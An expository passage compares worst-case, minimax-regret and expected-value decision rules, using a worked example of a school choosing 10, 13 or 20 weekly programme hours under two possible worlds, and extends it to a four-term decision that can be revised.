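How much weight the worst possibility deserves is a question for decision theory. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes two extremes in fields such as medicine: staying safe by never acting on a prediction, and pursuing the highest expected result despite a significant chance of a poor one. For the school, suppose the options are 10, 13 and 20 hours, and that either A or B is true.

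| Weekly hours | Gain in A | Gain in B | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 13 | 13 | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| 20 | 20 | −12 | −12 | 22 |

Under worst-case choice, the school picks 10 hours, the option whose lowest possible gain is highest. Under minimax regret, it picks the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how far the gain falls short of the best option's. At 13 hours, the school would gain 7 points less than the best option in A and 1 point less than the best in B, so the maximum regret is 7. The other two options have a higher maximum regret, so the school picks 13 hours.

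Calculating expected value requires a probability p for world B. The expected gains are 10 points for 10 hours, 13 − 4p for 13 hours and 20 − 32p for 20 hours. The best choice is 20 hours if p is below 25%, 13 hours if p is between 25% and 75%, and 10 hours if p is above 75%. The teacher, who puts p at 5%, should choose 20 hours, with an expected gain of 18.4 points. The sports coach, who puts p at 40%, should choose 13 hours, with an expected gain of 11.4 points. If the school adopts the teacher's probability, the three rules lead to three different programmes.

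A school that chooses by the worst case ignores how much it might gain. It would still pick 10 hours if 13 hours brought 1,000 points in world A. It would also stay at 10 hours under any smoothness assumption, since none guarantees even 10 points beyond the range of the trials.

Minimax regret takes account of possible gains and needs no probabilities, but the result depends on the list of options. Adding a 40-hour programme that would bring 40 points in A and −72 in B changes the largest regrets to 30 for 10 hours, 27 for 13, 22 for 20 and 82 for 40. The best choice under the rule is then 20 hours instead of 13, even though the only change was to add an option that is not chosen. However, the original choice of 13 hours does not depend on A and B being the only possibilities. With the original three options and only the assumption that L = 3, the largest regrets are 30, 21 and 30, so 13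 hours is still the best choice under the rule.

Expected value has neither problem, but it requires p, which cannot be estimated from the trials. It seems the best of the three rules when p can be estimated from a record of similar programmes. Even without such a record, the thresholds help because the teacher and the coach only have to decide which side of 25% and 75% p lies on.

These figures treat the decision as final. Suppose instead that the programme runs for four terms, that each option's average gain stays the same from term to term, and that the school can change the hours after seeing the first term's results. Starting at 13 hours and then switching to the best of the three options brings 13 + 3 × 20 = 73 points in world A and 9 + 3 × 10 = 39 in world B. Staying at 10 hours brings 40 in either world. Starting at 13 hours is then better on average than staying at 10 unless p exceeds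 97%, compared with 75% for a final decision. If p is below 25%, starting at 20 hours is better still. The advantage of being able to change the hours can disappear if the harm is delayed or lasting, which makes the worst-case rule easier to defend.
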